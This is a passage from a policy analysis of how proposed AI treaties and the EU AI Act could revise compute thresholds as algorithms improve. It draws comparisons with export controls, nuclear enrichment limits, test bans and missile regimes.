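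In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose regular review periods and continuing assessment by regulators and experts. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) go further in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, asking the EU to reconsider the role of compute thresholds altogether because distillation and specialised small models may quickly make them a poor guide to risk. Amazon and Microsoft supported that project, but its views are the authors' own.

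Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to and tens more models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The AI Act had then been in force for 20 months. Part of the reason for the delay may be that companies preparing for enforcement that August had some interest in a stable rule.

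The EU changed other parts of the law faster. The Commission proposed a package of amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, and Parliament and the member states completed it on 8 July 2026 (European Parliament and Council, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Commission had preferred to keep the threshold separate from this kind of simplification. The full legislative process, which requires two institutions to agree on a text, took less than eight months. The Commission's simpler power to change one number, which has no deadline, went unused for far longer.

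The threshold has also become too narrow in one respect, since it misses models such as Kimi K2.5, which nearly matches GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. Raising it would exclude more such models. Because the Commission can designate models individually, a higher threshold would be less risky for the EU than for a treaty without that power.

### Absolute and relative thresholds

Some of these disputes are about the purpose of the threshold. An absolute threshold, such as 10²⁵ FLOP, stays the same until someone changes it. A relative threshold, which moves with the technology, could cover the 10 to 20 models trained with the most compute, or every model more powerful than the best open one. The MTOPS limits were formally absolute, but officials reset them so often to stay just ahead of the mass market that they behaved like relative ones.

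A relative threshold suits a regulator with limited staff, because the number of models it has to examine stays about the same each year. It also suits an export control meant to preserve a lead over a rival. It is much less suitable for preventing a particular dangerous capability, because that capability does not become safer when stronger models appear.

Suppose the largest training run uses 10²⁶ FLOP, and a relative rule covers every run at least a tenth the size of the largest at the time, so the threshold starts at 10²⁵ FLOP. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, the threshold reaches 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP after two years. Suppose also that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 each year. A capability that needed 10²⁵ FLOP at the start would then need about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP after two years, or 1/144 of the new threshold.

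An absolute threshold of 10²⁵ would have missed this capability too, but only by a factor of 9.

A relative rule is easier to defend for capabilities that are dangerous mainly when they are new. If a model can find software flaws that nobody else can find, the danger may fall once defenders have similar models and repair their systems. A model that can design a deadly virus remains dangerous, because giving other people the same model does little to protect anyone. A treaty could use a relative threshold to decide which developers must submit to inspections and an absolute threshold to decide which training to forbid.

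### Which revisions were easy

The table compares the four cases. For the EU it runs only to April 2026.

| Limit | Time to revise | Direction of drift | Who resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| US computer exports (MTOPS) | 5 months to 3½ years between the increases after 1994; about 10 years to replace the measure | Covered more ordinary computers but missed clusters | Members of Congress, who opposed loosening |
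| US AI chips | 12 months for the 2023 change | Missed chips designed to fall just below it | Chip makers, who opposed tightening |
| Wassenaar lists | Annual revisions before 2022; most significant additions blocked since | Kept some outdated controls and left out new technologies | Russia |
| EU AI threshold | Unchanged after 20 months | Covered more models each year | No single opponent; the Commission had not committed to a change |

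Most of the successful revisions raised a limit, and an industry had asked for them. Computer makers lobbied for higher MTOPS limits, supplied the forecasts that justified them, and gained sales when the government agreed. In the EU, too, the main pressure has been to raise the threshold.

The parties to a treaty ban would instead need to lower its compute threshold. Each reduction would make some planned training runs illegal, so companies would have a reason to oppose it, and their governments might agree with them. The chip rule of October 2023 is the only clear example in this section of a government tightening a computing limit because technology had got around it. That government acted alone, and about two years later it was approving sales of more powerful chips.

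This strengthens the case for scheduled reductions like those in the ozone agreement. The EU's limit stayed the same when the Commission did nothing. With a schedule, the limit would fall unless the parties agreed to stop it, so a state that wanted to protect its companies could not just block a vote and would have to win one to keep the limit from falling.

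## How draft AI agreements would keep their definitions current

No existing treaty bans large AI training runs, but several groups of researchers have drafted procedures for updating one. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. They call superintelligence "a moving target" and do not rely on any single definition to keep up with it. Their draft combines a broad ban with numerical limits, a list of permitted methods and restrictions on research. A technical body can propose changes to most of the details.

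### What the MIRI draft prohibits

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as any AI with enough superhuman ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Because this wording mentions no techniques, new ones cannot make it obsolete. But nobody can safely test a system against it, so under their draft agreement, the parties presume that anyone who trains a model above the agreement's limits without authorisation was trying to create superintelligence. An inspector then only has to show that the training run exceeded the limits.

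The draft includes no specific way to rebut this presumption, though an accused state has five days to explain itself under the general procedure for disputes. An error could have very serious consequences, because the draft allows states to sabotage a project aimed at superintelligence or, as a last resort, to use military force against it. A disagreement about how to count FLOP matters much more here than under an export rule, where the usual penalty is a fine or the loss of a licence.

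The draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³, and it requires approval and monitoring for any run above 10²². The separate post-training limit is mainly for older models, because by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, and nobody could withdraw the ones with open weights. Scher and colleagues set the 10²⁴ limit slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, partly to leave a buffer for better algorithms. They describe all their numbers as guesses.

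The draft counting rule addresses one kind of drift in advance. A developer must report the operations it performed or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher, so it cannot halve its total by switching to 8-bit numbers. The rule does less about distillation, because a "training run" means only computation that adjusts a model's own parameters. In the DeepSeek-R1 example, generating the teacher's text and training an existing student model on it took about 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of the amount at which monitoring begins.

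### A list of permitted techniques

Any training run above 10²² FLOP would be allowed to use only methods on an "AI Technique Whitelist". The list would cover model designs, training algorithms, ways of producing and selecting data, and ways of dividing the work among chips. Before training started, American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would check the developer's code against the list, and both would have to approve the run in writing.

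A list of banned techniques covers only those its drafters know about, so new techniques start out legal. A whitelist reverses this default by banning new techniques above 10²² FLOP until the technical body approves them, much as governments treat new medicines. Updates still lag behind inventions, but a slow committee now delays useful methods instead of leaving dangerous ones legal.

A whitelist also prohibits doubtful cases by default. Suppose the list includes on-policy distillation, and a developer wants to use the cheaper variant in which the teacher model scores all the student model's answers in advance. If the inspectors cannot agree on whether the entry covers this variant, they withhold approval and the run does not go ahead.

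This approach is over-inclusive because it also restricts harmless models. Suppose a group of hospitals wants to spend 2 × 10²² FLOP on a model that reads medical scans, using a better training algorithm that appeared last month. The hospitals would have to wait for approval, or use an older method and pay for more computation. This burden grows as the approved methods fall further behind the best ones. To limit it, Scher and colleagues would let the technical body authorise exceptions for medicine, self-driving vehicles and safety testing, including some above 10²⁴ FLOP. The body could also approve a set of small changes that a developer may make during a run.

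The draft does not specify how narrowly the list should describe each technique. An entry for "reinforcement learning" would allow almost any new version, including dangerous ones, while an entry for one algorithm with particular settings would require engineers to get permission for changes they now make every week.

The whitelist does not apply below the monitoring limit of 10²² FLOP, and more training would fall below that limit as algorithms improved. If algorithms became 3 to 10 times more efficient each year, a run that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in about two to four years. The parties would have to lower the monitoring limit as well as the limit for the ban to keep such runs under the whitelist.

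Methods that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as better prompting, also fall outside the list. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that running existing models (inference) did not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. They wanted an agreement before that changed, since controls on inference would have to be more invasive. AI systems now do part of the research that improves AI, so that 2025 judgement is now harder to rely on.

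### Thirty days, then two vetoes

The draft creates a Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General and, above it, an Executive Council. The council's first members are the United States and China. Updating a limit works like this:

1. The technical body proposes the change through the Director-General.
2. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can change the FLOP limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research immediately.
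3. The emergency change lasts thirty days.
4. After that it stays in force only if the United States and China both agree.

Thirty days is short even for AI, since the compute needed for a given capability falls by about 9% in that time if it falls threefold a year, and by about 17% if it falls tenfold. An ozone-style adjustment, by contrast, takes 14 months. The emergency power also helps with sudden jumps, which Scher and colleagues fear more than steady progress because they come with little warning. They cite an estimate that the Transformer design cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

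The old limit returns on day 31 if either government refuses to confirm the change. Scher and colleagues present the need for consensus as a strength, because neither country can loosen the limits alone when companies or voters press for it. That is true of the number itself, but a fixed number becomes a looser limit in practice as algorithms improve. A government that wants a weaker agreement can therefore veto each reduction, without having to persuade anyone to raise the limit.

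A veto has the opposite effect on the whitelist, where doing nothing keeps new techniques illegal.

| If the two governments cannot agree on | What stays in force | Effect as AI improves |
|---|---|---|
| A lower FLOP limit | The old limit | Developers can legally train more dangerous models |
| A new technique for the whitelist | The bar on using it above 10²² FLOP | More harmless training stays illegal |
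| A new category of restricted research | The old categories | New lines of dangerous research may remain legal |

Drafters could remove the first problem by letting an emergency reduction stand until both governments vote to lift it. That would give the Director-General a great deal of power, because he or she could tighten the limits repeatedly with the support of only one government. The council can dismiss the Director-General, but its decisions require consensus, so the government that supports the reductions could presumably block the dismissal. A timetable of automatic reductions, like the one in the ozone agreement, would leave less to the Director-General's discretion.

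Some of the procedure is also ambiguous. One article of the draft has the technical body "propose" ordinary changes, while another lets it make them itself, subject to a veto. If a government stays silent, a change may fail under the first wording but would succeed under the second. It is unclear whether the Director-General could reissue the same emergency change on day 31.

### The earlier version

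MIRI had already published a treaty text on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The treaty text set the same limits but had a very different procedure for changing them. Under Article XIV, the secretariat could change definitions with a majority vote of the Executive Council, so no single member could block a lower limit.

Amendments to the main articles were harder to make because they needed the acceptance of every party. But if the council recommended an amendment, it counted as approved unless a state rejected it within 90 days. The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows 90 days for objections to changes in its annexes.

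| Change | Earlier text | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP limit or technical definition | Majority of the council | Either the United States or China can block it |
| Amendment to the main articles | Any party can block it | Either the United States or China can block it |
| Approval of a run above 10²² FLOP | Automatic after 30 days' silence, unless the agency asks for more time | Written approval from both countries' inspectors |

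The earlier rule would better keep the FLOP limit current if the United States and China accepted it, but neither is likely to let other governments outvote it on what its own companies may train. The later version reflects Scher and colleagues' view that an agreement cannot work without both countries and that its rules should accommodate them.

Other differences show how quickly a technical text needs revision. *Article IV* of the earlier version had no whitelist and repeated the numbers 10²² and 10²⁴ in several clauses. The November draft defines each threshold once and refers to it by name, which avoids the mistake American officials made when they raised the MTOPS limit but forgot to update a clause elsewhere. *Article II* of the earlier version measured a chip cluster only by its speed, and the November draft adds memory to make it harder for a developer to spread one illegal training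 run across many small clusters.

### Agreeing in advance to unknown rules

Under the November draft, an amendment takes effect once the Executive Council agrees on it, and it binds every party. This replaces the usual rule that an amendment binds only the states that accept it. States outside the council can suggest amendments, which the council may ignore, and can attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote.

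A government that joined would therefore be accepting limits and research bans that the United States and China had yet to write. Leaving would be difficult, because a departing state must give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Other states may still use force if it then pursues superintelligence. The ozone treaty also binds countries that oppose an adjustment, but it lets them vote on it.

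Scher and colleagues answer that an agreement adapts faster when fewer governments have to approve each change. The council can add members and invite other states to its discussions. But each new member would have a veto, so adding members would make the definitions harder to update. The draft also cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which left the details of nuclear inspections to be settled later. This precedent is weaker than it looks, because each country negotiated those details for itself with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

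Legislatures would face a similar choice. None of the draft's 15 articles covers ratification, but its notes mention laws that Congress passed to carry out earlier treaties, including a 1998 act on chemical weapons and amendments to the Clean Air Act for the ozone agreement. Those laws show that a legislature can put a treaty's technical rules into domestic law, but not that it can do so within thirty days. American regulations on the Novichok agents appeared seven months after the treaty change took effect, and an emergency FLOP limit would have expired long before then.

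A statute could avoid the delay by banning training above "the limit currently in force under the agreement" instead of stating a number. Companies would then have to follow an international official's decision that no legislator had seen, and some would surely challenge it in court. Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual path to the full agreement that starts with the United States and China notifying each other of training runs above agreed thresholds. Legislators could then see how often the thresholds need to change before giving up control over them.

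### Research close to the boundary

The draft restricts research because its FLOP limits would otherwise wear away. It covers four kinds of work:

- Training methods that would significantly improve general-purpose AI or "dramatically" reduce the compute it needs
- Methods for training outside monitored facilities or evading the FLOP limits
- Better ways to manufacture AI chips
- Designs for faster or more efficient chips

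A division of the technical body would classify each restricted activity as either prohibited or "controlled", meaning it could continue under monitoring. Work on a specific application, such as drug discovery, would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities.

Many projects would be hard to place on either side of that line. For example, a team with a narrow purpose, such as working on medical scans, might find a general training method that halves the compute needed for any neural network.

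The word "dramatically" is also a problem, because officials who judged each paper separately could approve every change without noticing how much compute the changes save together. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, no single change halved the compute needed, but the modern design as a whole saved far more.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", and they do not claim to have found a precise boundary. They propose a permanent office that would answer researchers' questions and revise the categories, while national agencies kept in touch with people whose work is close to the boundary. They think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. The office could also extend the restrictions beyond machine learning if another approach began to look dangerous.

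The proposal's main precedent is American nuclear secrecy. Since 1946 the law has treated certain information about atomic weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, unless officials release it. As with the whitelist, anything new is restricted by default, and officials decide day to day where the boundary lies. The courts have never settled whether this rule is constitutional when applied to private citizens. The government dropped a 1979 case that might have decided the question.

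An office like this can keep a vague category up to date, but researchers also need to know the rules before they start. If the Director-General suddenly changes what the category covers, a project that was legal when it began could become a violation. The draft's channel for reporting accidental discoveries would help, and the draft could add a grace period for work already under way.

### Other ways to revise a limit

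Under Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's draft Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence (2023), the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the compute threshold, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a survey of such proposals by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025). Miotti and Wasil acknowledge that dangerous systems will need less compute over time, but their draft includes no voting rule for the review. Without one, changing the threshold might require an ordinary amendment, and any state could keep the old threshold. Heim and Koessler think thresholds may need revising every couple of months, which is too often for a diplomatic conference.

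*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* gives the job to a panel of experts and suggests how they could choose the threshold. They would track a broad set of capability tests and lower the threshold when a model reached a given score with less compute than any earlier model. If the new model needed a quarter of the compute, for example, the panel might cut the threshold to a quarter of its previous level. This ties the threshold to the least compute known to achieve a capability, which the erosion formula depends on. The proposal does not use tests to decide whether a particular model is dangerous, because tests can miss unknown risks. It also calls for a substantial safety margin.

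The panel could learn only from models whose developers disclosed them, and MIRI's agreement would have the same problem. Under both versions of the agreement (*Article XIII* in the earlier one), officials would test declared models to see whether the limits needed to change. But in the November draft, declared runs above 10²² FLOP may use only approved techniques, so those models would provide little evidence about unapproved methods.

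Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty, under which developers could train models above a compute threshold if they passed audits of their models, security and management. National AI safety institutes would set and revise the threshold and decide how to count FLOP, and governments would have to pause any model that the institutes judged too risky. Because the audits can clear harmless models, an outdated threshold would do less harm than it would under a ban on training above it, though a dangerous model below the threshold would still escape the audits.

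Leaving revisions to technical institutes should be quicker than calling a conference of governments, but the institutes would need a way to settle disagreements. It is also unclear who would represent China, which had no official national institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, though other researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

While most of these designs deal with tightening limits, Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks when states should relax them. A good condition for relaxing a limit would show accurately whether the risks had fallen, be easy to verify, leave governments enough control over their own affairs and, ideally, have worked before. Finke ranks accuracy first and national control second, arguing that governments will change their minds about AI faster than about most subjects and may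 cheat if they have no legal way out.

None of the arms-control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty, so the paper recommends working out such conditions later. Under its proposal, a compute limit would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end.

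This resembles the balloon ban of 1899 and has the same weakness. An extension requires agreement, so a state that wants the limit to end can refuse to extend it. Finke recognises that developers who expected the limit to expire could spend the five years preparing. Finke would also let a state withdraw with four months' notice, rather than the twelve in the MIRI draft, because a country outside the agreement might build a large data centre in about four months.

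An unchanged limit would also become less strict in effect over five years. If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of 3 a year, it falls by a factor of 243 over the period. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would then allow a model as capable as one that requires 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. Finke accepts that AI would keep improving under a compute limit, so the parties would need to lower the limit during the five years to keep it equally strict until any relaxation at the end.

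The Council of Europe's framework convention avoids these procedures by setting no technical limits. It commits states to keeping their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to a summary of the Council of Europe (2024) convention, it "does not regulate technology" so that it can "stand the test of time". A better training algorithm cannot make a duty to respect human rights obsolete. But the convention gives inspectors no number or technique to check, and two governments could comply with it and still disagree about whether to allow a particular training run.

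Framework conventions often leave such details to later agreements called protocols. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, recommend that an AI convention list its planned protocols at the start, with a date for negotiating each one. States could then accept the general principles before anyone had agreed on specific numbers, such as compute limits. They would normally still have to ratify each protocol, so a state that disliked a compute limit could join the convention without accepting the limit.

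## Whether the difficulty is lasting or temporary

The drafters of these agreements expect the parties to keep revising the numbers in them. Even a slow procedure might be good enough if the technology settled after one or two revisions. The difficulty will last as long as AI keeps changing faster than governments can revise the terms, as it does now. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. But a treaty could narrow this gap by slowing research and giving its parties a quicker way to act.

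### The margin a slow procedure needs

The danger point, D, is the least training compute that can produce a dangerous capability. Better algorithms lower it by a factor of g each year. If a revised limit takes effect L years after officials gather the evidence for it, the danger point will have fallen to D/gᴸ by then. The parties therefore have to set the limit at D/gᴸ or lower, because any higher limit would be too loose from its first day.

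The table shows this margin for three update lags. The longest, 27 months, is the time between the Salisbury poisoning and the entry into force of the new chemical entries. The shortest, one month, is a fair allowance for an emergency change like those in the MIRI draft. The eight-month lag adds to that month the seven months states spent deciding to propose a change after Salisbury.

| Yearly factor g | 27 months | 8 months | 1 month |
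|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 180 | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| 60 | 10,000 | 15 | 1.4 |

Suppose the danger point is 10²⁶ FLOP today. With a lag of 27 months, the limit has to be about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP if g is 3 and 6 × 10²³ if g is 10, so the proposed limit of 10²⁴ is low enough in the first case but not in the second. If g is 60, the limit has to be 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100 chips can perform in a week. Those chips cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A limit that low would stop a great deal of harmless work. With a lag of one month, the parties hardly need to know g.

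The margin must also cover the time between revisions. If a new limit takes effect every R years, the margin grows to g^(L + R). Yearly revisions with a one-month lag need a margin of 3.3 if g is 3 and 12 if g is 10, so a fast procedure achieves much less if the parties seldom use it.

The formula assumes smooth progress. A sudden advance like the Transformer, which cut the compute needed about sevenfold, would use up most of a twelvefold margin, leaving about five months if g is 3. The formula also omits gains from distillation and inference, and it treats D as known.

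It also leaves out the growth of computing power. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that pause AI development together while their stocks of chips keep growing. A country that starts cheating later in the pause has more chips, so it needs less time to reach the frozen frontier. In Gan's main example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated from the start, 8.6 months if it began after a year and 5.7 months if it began after two. Inspectors who took ten months to discover the cheating would be in time if it began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began a year in.

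Gan calculates that after about 19 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, since they depend on assumed payoffs and on compute that doubles every six months. Lowering the FLOP limit does nothing to address the underlying problem, so the parties would have to limit the number of chips or catch cheats faster.

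### Why the difficulty might pass

The terms for a technology often become more stable as it matures. Parts of AI may already have matured, since the Transformer has been the standard design for language models for years. But reasoning models weakened the link between training compute and capability without replacing the Transformer, so a legal term can still become unstable when the underlying design stays the same.

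Careful drafting does not remove the difficulty. The US Copyright Act of 1976 was meant to be technology-neutral, yet home video recorders and later digital streaming led to disputes that lawmakers had not foreseen, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). AI terminology may settle eventually, but drafters have no good reason to expect this within the first few years of a treaty.

A compute limit might slow the progress that makes it obsolete if large gains depend on large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute the experiments in each original paper used. About half the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with only eight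 H100 chips. Nine of the 36 used negligible compute.

This evidence is less decisive than it sounds. A simple count gives a minor adjustment the same weight as a breakthrough, and the estimates leave out failed experiments and many later tests at larger scale. However, the Transformer was a breakthrough, and the experiments in its original paper took only about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1/250 of the amount at which monitoring would begin under the MIRI draft. A cap at 10²⁴ FLOP would not have prevented its invention, and would have allowed much larger experiments to test how well it scaled.

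Future innovations may need more compute. Among innovations that used a meaningful amount, compute use grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued, the median for this group would reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. A cap at that level could then begin to slow research, unless researchers responded to scarcity by turning to methods that need less compute.

Restricting research directly could have a much larger effect. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) informally estimates that outlawing frontier research would reduce effort on it to 1–10% of its earlier level, since most companies and investors obey the law. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement.

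If effort fell by 90% and the logarithm of g fell in proportion, a g of 10 would become about 1.3, and the margin for a 27-month lag would drop from 180 to less than 2. If progress instead depended on the square root of effort, as Gan assumes for research compute, g would fall to about 2 and the margin to about 5. Under either assumption, a procedure as slow as the one used to list the Novichok agents would be tolerable.

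The best reason to think the difficulty could be temporary is that a treaty could forbid research that would make its definition of AI outdated. But the treaty would then have to define that research, and that definition could also go out of date.

Fast procedures are a weaker reason for optimism, because they shorten only the final stage of a revision. In the table, seven months of hesitation raises the margin at a g of 10 from 1.2 to 4.6, even though the emergency procedure itself takes no longer. A government can also prolong the lag indefinitely by vetoing the revision.

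### Why the difficulty might last

Once researchers know a more efficient way to train a model, governments can't make them forget it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and classifies each by how easily governments could reverse it.

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling; the development of catastrophically dangerous models; their release; the release of autonomous models |
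| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread across many sites; failed research restrictions; dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes |
| Reversible | Subverted chip monitoring; the influence of AI companies; refusal to accept international verification; weak deterrence and enforcement |

Most of the political obstacles are reversible, but most of the technical changes that lower the point at which AI becomes dangerous are not. A government that refused inspections in 2026 can agree to them in 2030, but its limit will have to account for the algorithms that exist by then.

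The parties have to keep revising the limit only if discoveries keep coming. If discoveries stopped, the parties could lower the limit once to match the best known methods and then leave it alone, even though knowledge of those methods is permanent.

AI systems could prolong the difficulty by doing AI research themselves. Scher expects them to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time an agreement enters into force. If AI made the remaining researchers ten times as productive, it would offset a 90% cut in human research effort. AI systems that do research are also easier to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, especially if small models can do the work on consumer hardware.

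Automation also has some advantages for governments. They can monitor AI systems more intrusively than people, with fewer legal and moral objections. Automated researchers also need chips to test many of their ideas, though nobody outside the companies knows how much a chip shortage would slow them. On balance, automation still makes a low g much harder to count on, because a research ban that works on a few thousand employees may not work on software.

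A method that needed little specialised hardware would cause a different problem. The *International Agreement* draft raises the possibility that approaches other than deep learning, the training of large neural networks, could use far less computation. Barnett calls a dramatically more efficient paradigm speculative, and it is a poor basis for predicting failure. But if one emerged, a FLOP limit low enough to cover it would also cover ordinary computing. Revising the number faster would not help, and the parties to a treaty that relied only on FLOP would need another kind of definition.

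The parties also have to estimate the danger point without seeing a dangerous model. Barnett points out that nobody knows what capabilities a system will have before it is trained, and that governments may recognise a dangerous threshold only after passing it. If the real danger point is ten times lower than officials believe, they lose about two years of margin at a g of 3. An extra safety factor of ten would cover that error. But they can't know how large the error is, and a successful ban prevents the training runs they would need to find out.

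### How long the parties could keep lowering the limit

A compute limit cannot keep falling forever, because at some point nobody can enforce it. Scher considers a cluster of eight H100 chips, or experiments totalling about 10²¹ FLOP, effectively undetectable. If a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, it will take 10²¹ after about ten and a half years if g is 3, five years if g is 10, and less than three years if g is 60. Better chips would shorten these times, since a hidden cluster of the same size could perform more computation.

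The need to keep lowering compute limits as algorithms improve is therefore probably temporary. If algorithmic progress slows, the limit will rarely need revision, and the parties can use an ordinary annex procedure. If it doesn't, the limit will eventually be too low for inspectors to enforce, and the parties will have to rely on something else, such as a ban on dangerous uses or closer control of existing models.

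Barnett sees no clear sign that the rapid rise in AI capabilities is slowing. The better outcome therefore depends mainly on whether governments can restrict research, including research done by AI, before the danger point falls too low.

### Three technical limits that lasted

Some numerical thresholds in arms control have stayed in use for decades. One is the line between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that most readily sustains a chain reaction, and the International Atomic Energy Agency classes uranium as highly enriched when that share reaches 20%. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's page *Highly (or High-) enriched uranium*, last reviewed in August 2026, gives the same figure.

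Brown and Glaser (2016), in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*, trace the figure to a 1954 memorandum by Lawrence Hafstad, who directed reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission. Hafstad judged uranium enriched to 10% safe in any quantity. Between 10% and 20%, he would have limited how much any one country could hold:

kilograms of uranium = 2 / C^1.7

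where C is the fraction of uranium-235. At 20% this gives 31 kilograms, enough in theory for a one-kiloton bomb, though making it "would require the utmost ingenuity". The choice of 20% was a compromise, since weaker fuel would have made research reactors more expensive and less useful. A single reactor of a popular type held 20 to 30 kilograms, so the limit on quantity was impractical, and officials soon abandoned it and then forgot it.

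The 20% line for low-enriched uranium sets no limit on quantity, which now matters because designers of new reactors want hundreds or thousands of kilograms of fuel enriched to 19.75%. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) argue that uranium enriched above about 12% could make a practical weapon. They estimate that several hundred to 1,000 kilograms of the 19.75% fuel could produce an explosion at least as large as the one at Hiroshima. They add that computer tools for designing weapons have spread, and recommend limiting the enrichment of power-reactor fuel to below 10% to 12%.

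In *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium* (2024), Cosgrove and Read find this unconvincing and say that a lower limit would do real harm to nuclear technology. IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025) reports that in January 2025 the US nuclear security agency said it was finalising plans for an outside study of the risks.

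After seventy years, experts are arguing over whether the enrichment limit should be 20 percent or about 12. Nuclear physics largely determines how much uranium of a given enrichment can explode, and new discoveries don't cut that amount threefold every year. Even so, the limit worked well partly because of industry practice, since civilian reactors used so little of this fuel.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 prohibits underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons. FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* explains that this stopped the two superpowers from testing weapons above the fractional-megaton range, as they had often done in the 1960s. The limit applies to the size of the explosion, and a kiloton means the same whatever the bomb's design. In 1976 the parties closed a loophole by signing a second treaty, which covers nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as excavation.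 The U.S. Department of State's *PNE Treaty* explains that they did this because there is no essential technical difference between nuclear weapons and the devices used for peaceful explosions.

The treaty's 150-kiloton limit stayed clear, but better technology reduced its military importance. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of its yield, so a missile that lands twice as close to its target needs only an eighth of the yield to do the same damage. Better guidance could therefore make up for a smaller warhead, much as better algorithms make up for less compute, and 150 kilotons could destroy more in 1990 than in 1974.

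The limits on missile exports came under more strain. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary group founded in 1987 that now has 35 countries, presume that they should refuse to export any system able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The limits were meant to stop the spread of systems that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Large surveillance drones later exceeded both limits. Christopher Ford, then a senior State Department official, argued in the New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* that many of these drones posed no such nuclear threat, and called the regime "gravely out of date" for them.

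The United States began proposing changes in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). In July 2020, without waiting for its partners' agreement, it announced that it would treat selected drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour as a less sensitive category. In September 2025 it went further and said it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. An American official said the aim was to become "the premier drone provider" instead of leaving the market to Turkey and China, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*.

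The numbers 300 and 500 are still in the guidelines, but their largest supporter now applies them differently. Critics worry that other members will use the precedent to loosen controls on missiles. The regime also has a safeguard that doesn't depend on the numbers, under which members should presume against exporting any missile, listed or not, if they judge that the buyer intends it for weapons of mass destruction.

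A FLOP limit is most like the missile limits. Both use a measurable quantity as a proxy for danger, and in each case companies want to sell useful products that exceed the limit. No known law links an amount of training compute to a dangerous ability the way physics links enrichment to an explosion. A rule limiting how long an autonomous weapon may operate is closer to the test ban, because it restricts the activity directly.

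### From an outdated definition to a pointless treaty

Sceptics of an AI treaty need to argue separately that any fixed definition becomes outdated, that no definition can be kept current, and that a treaty is pointless. They can move from one claim to the next as if each followed from the one before.

The first claim is right about compute thresholds and benchmark scores but not about all definitions, since the general purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention has covered new poisons without amendment. Definitions also expire in different ways and at different speeds. The 20% line became debatable after decades, while a FLOP limit could miss the systems it was written for within a year or two.

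Even if every fixed definition expired, governments could keep one current by revising it and leaving a margin for the time this takes. This fails only if the required margin is intolerable, as it probably is with a 27-month lag and a g of 60, or if a new method makes the measure itself useless. With shorter lags and lower values of g, the main obstacle is agreement. On 19 October 2026, China announced new thresholds for its own drone exports, to take effect 30 days later (Chen, 2026, *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*). They tighten controls on some riskier items and ease exports of others now common in civilian use. The missile regime's members have needed much longer to deal with the same technology because they have to persuade one another.

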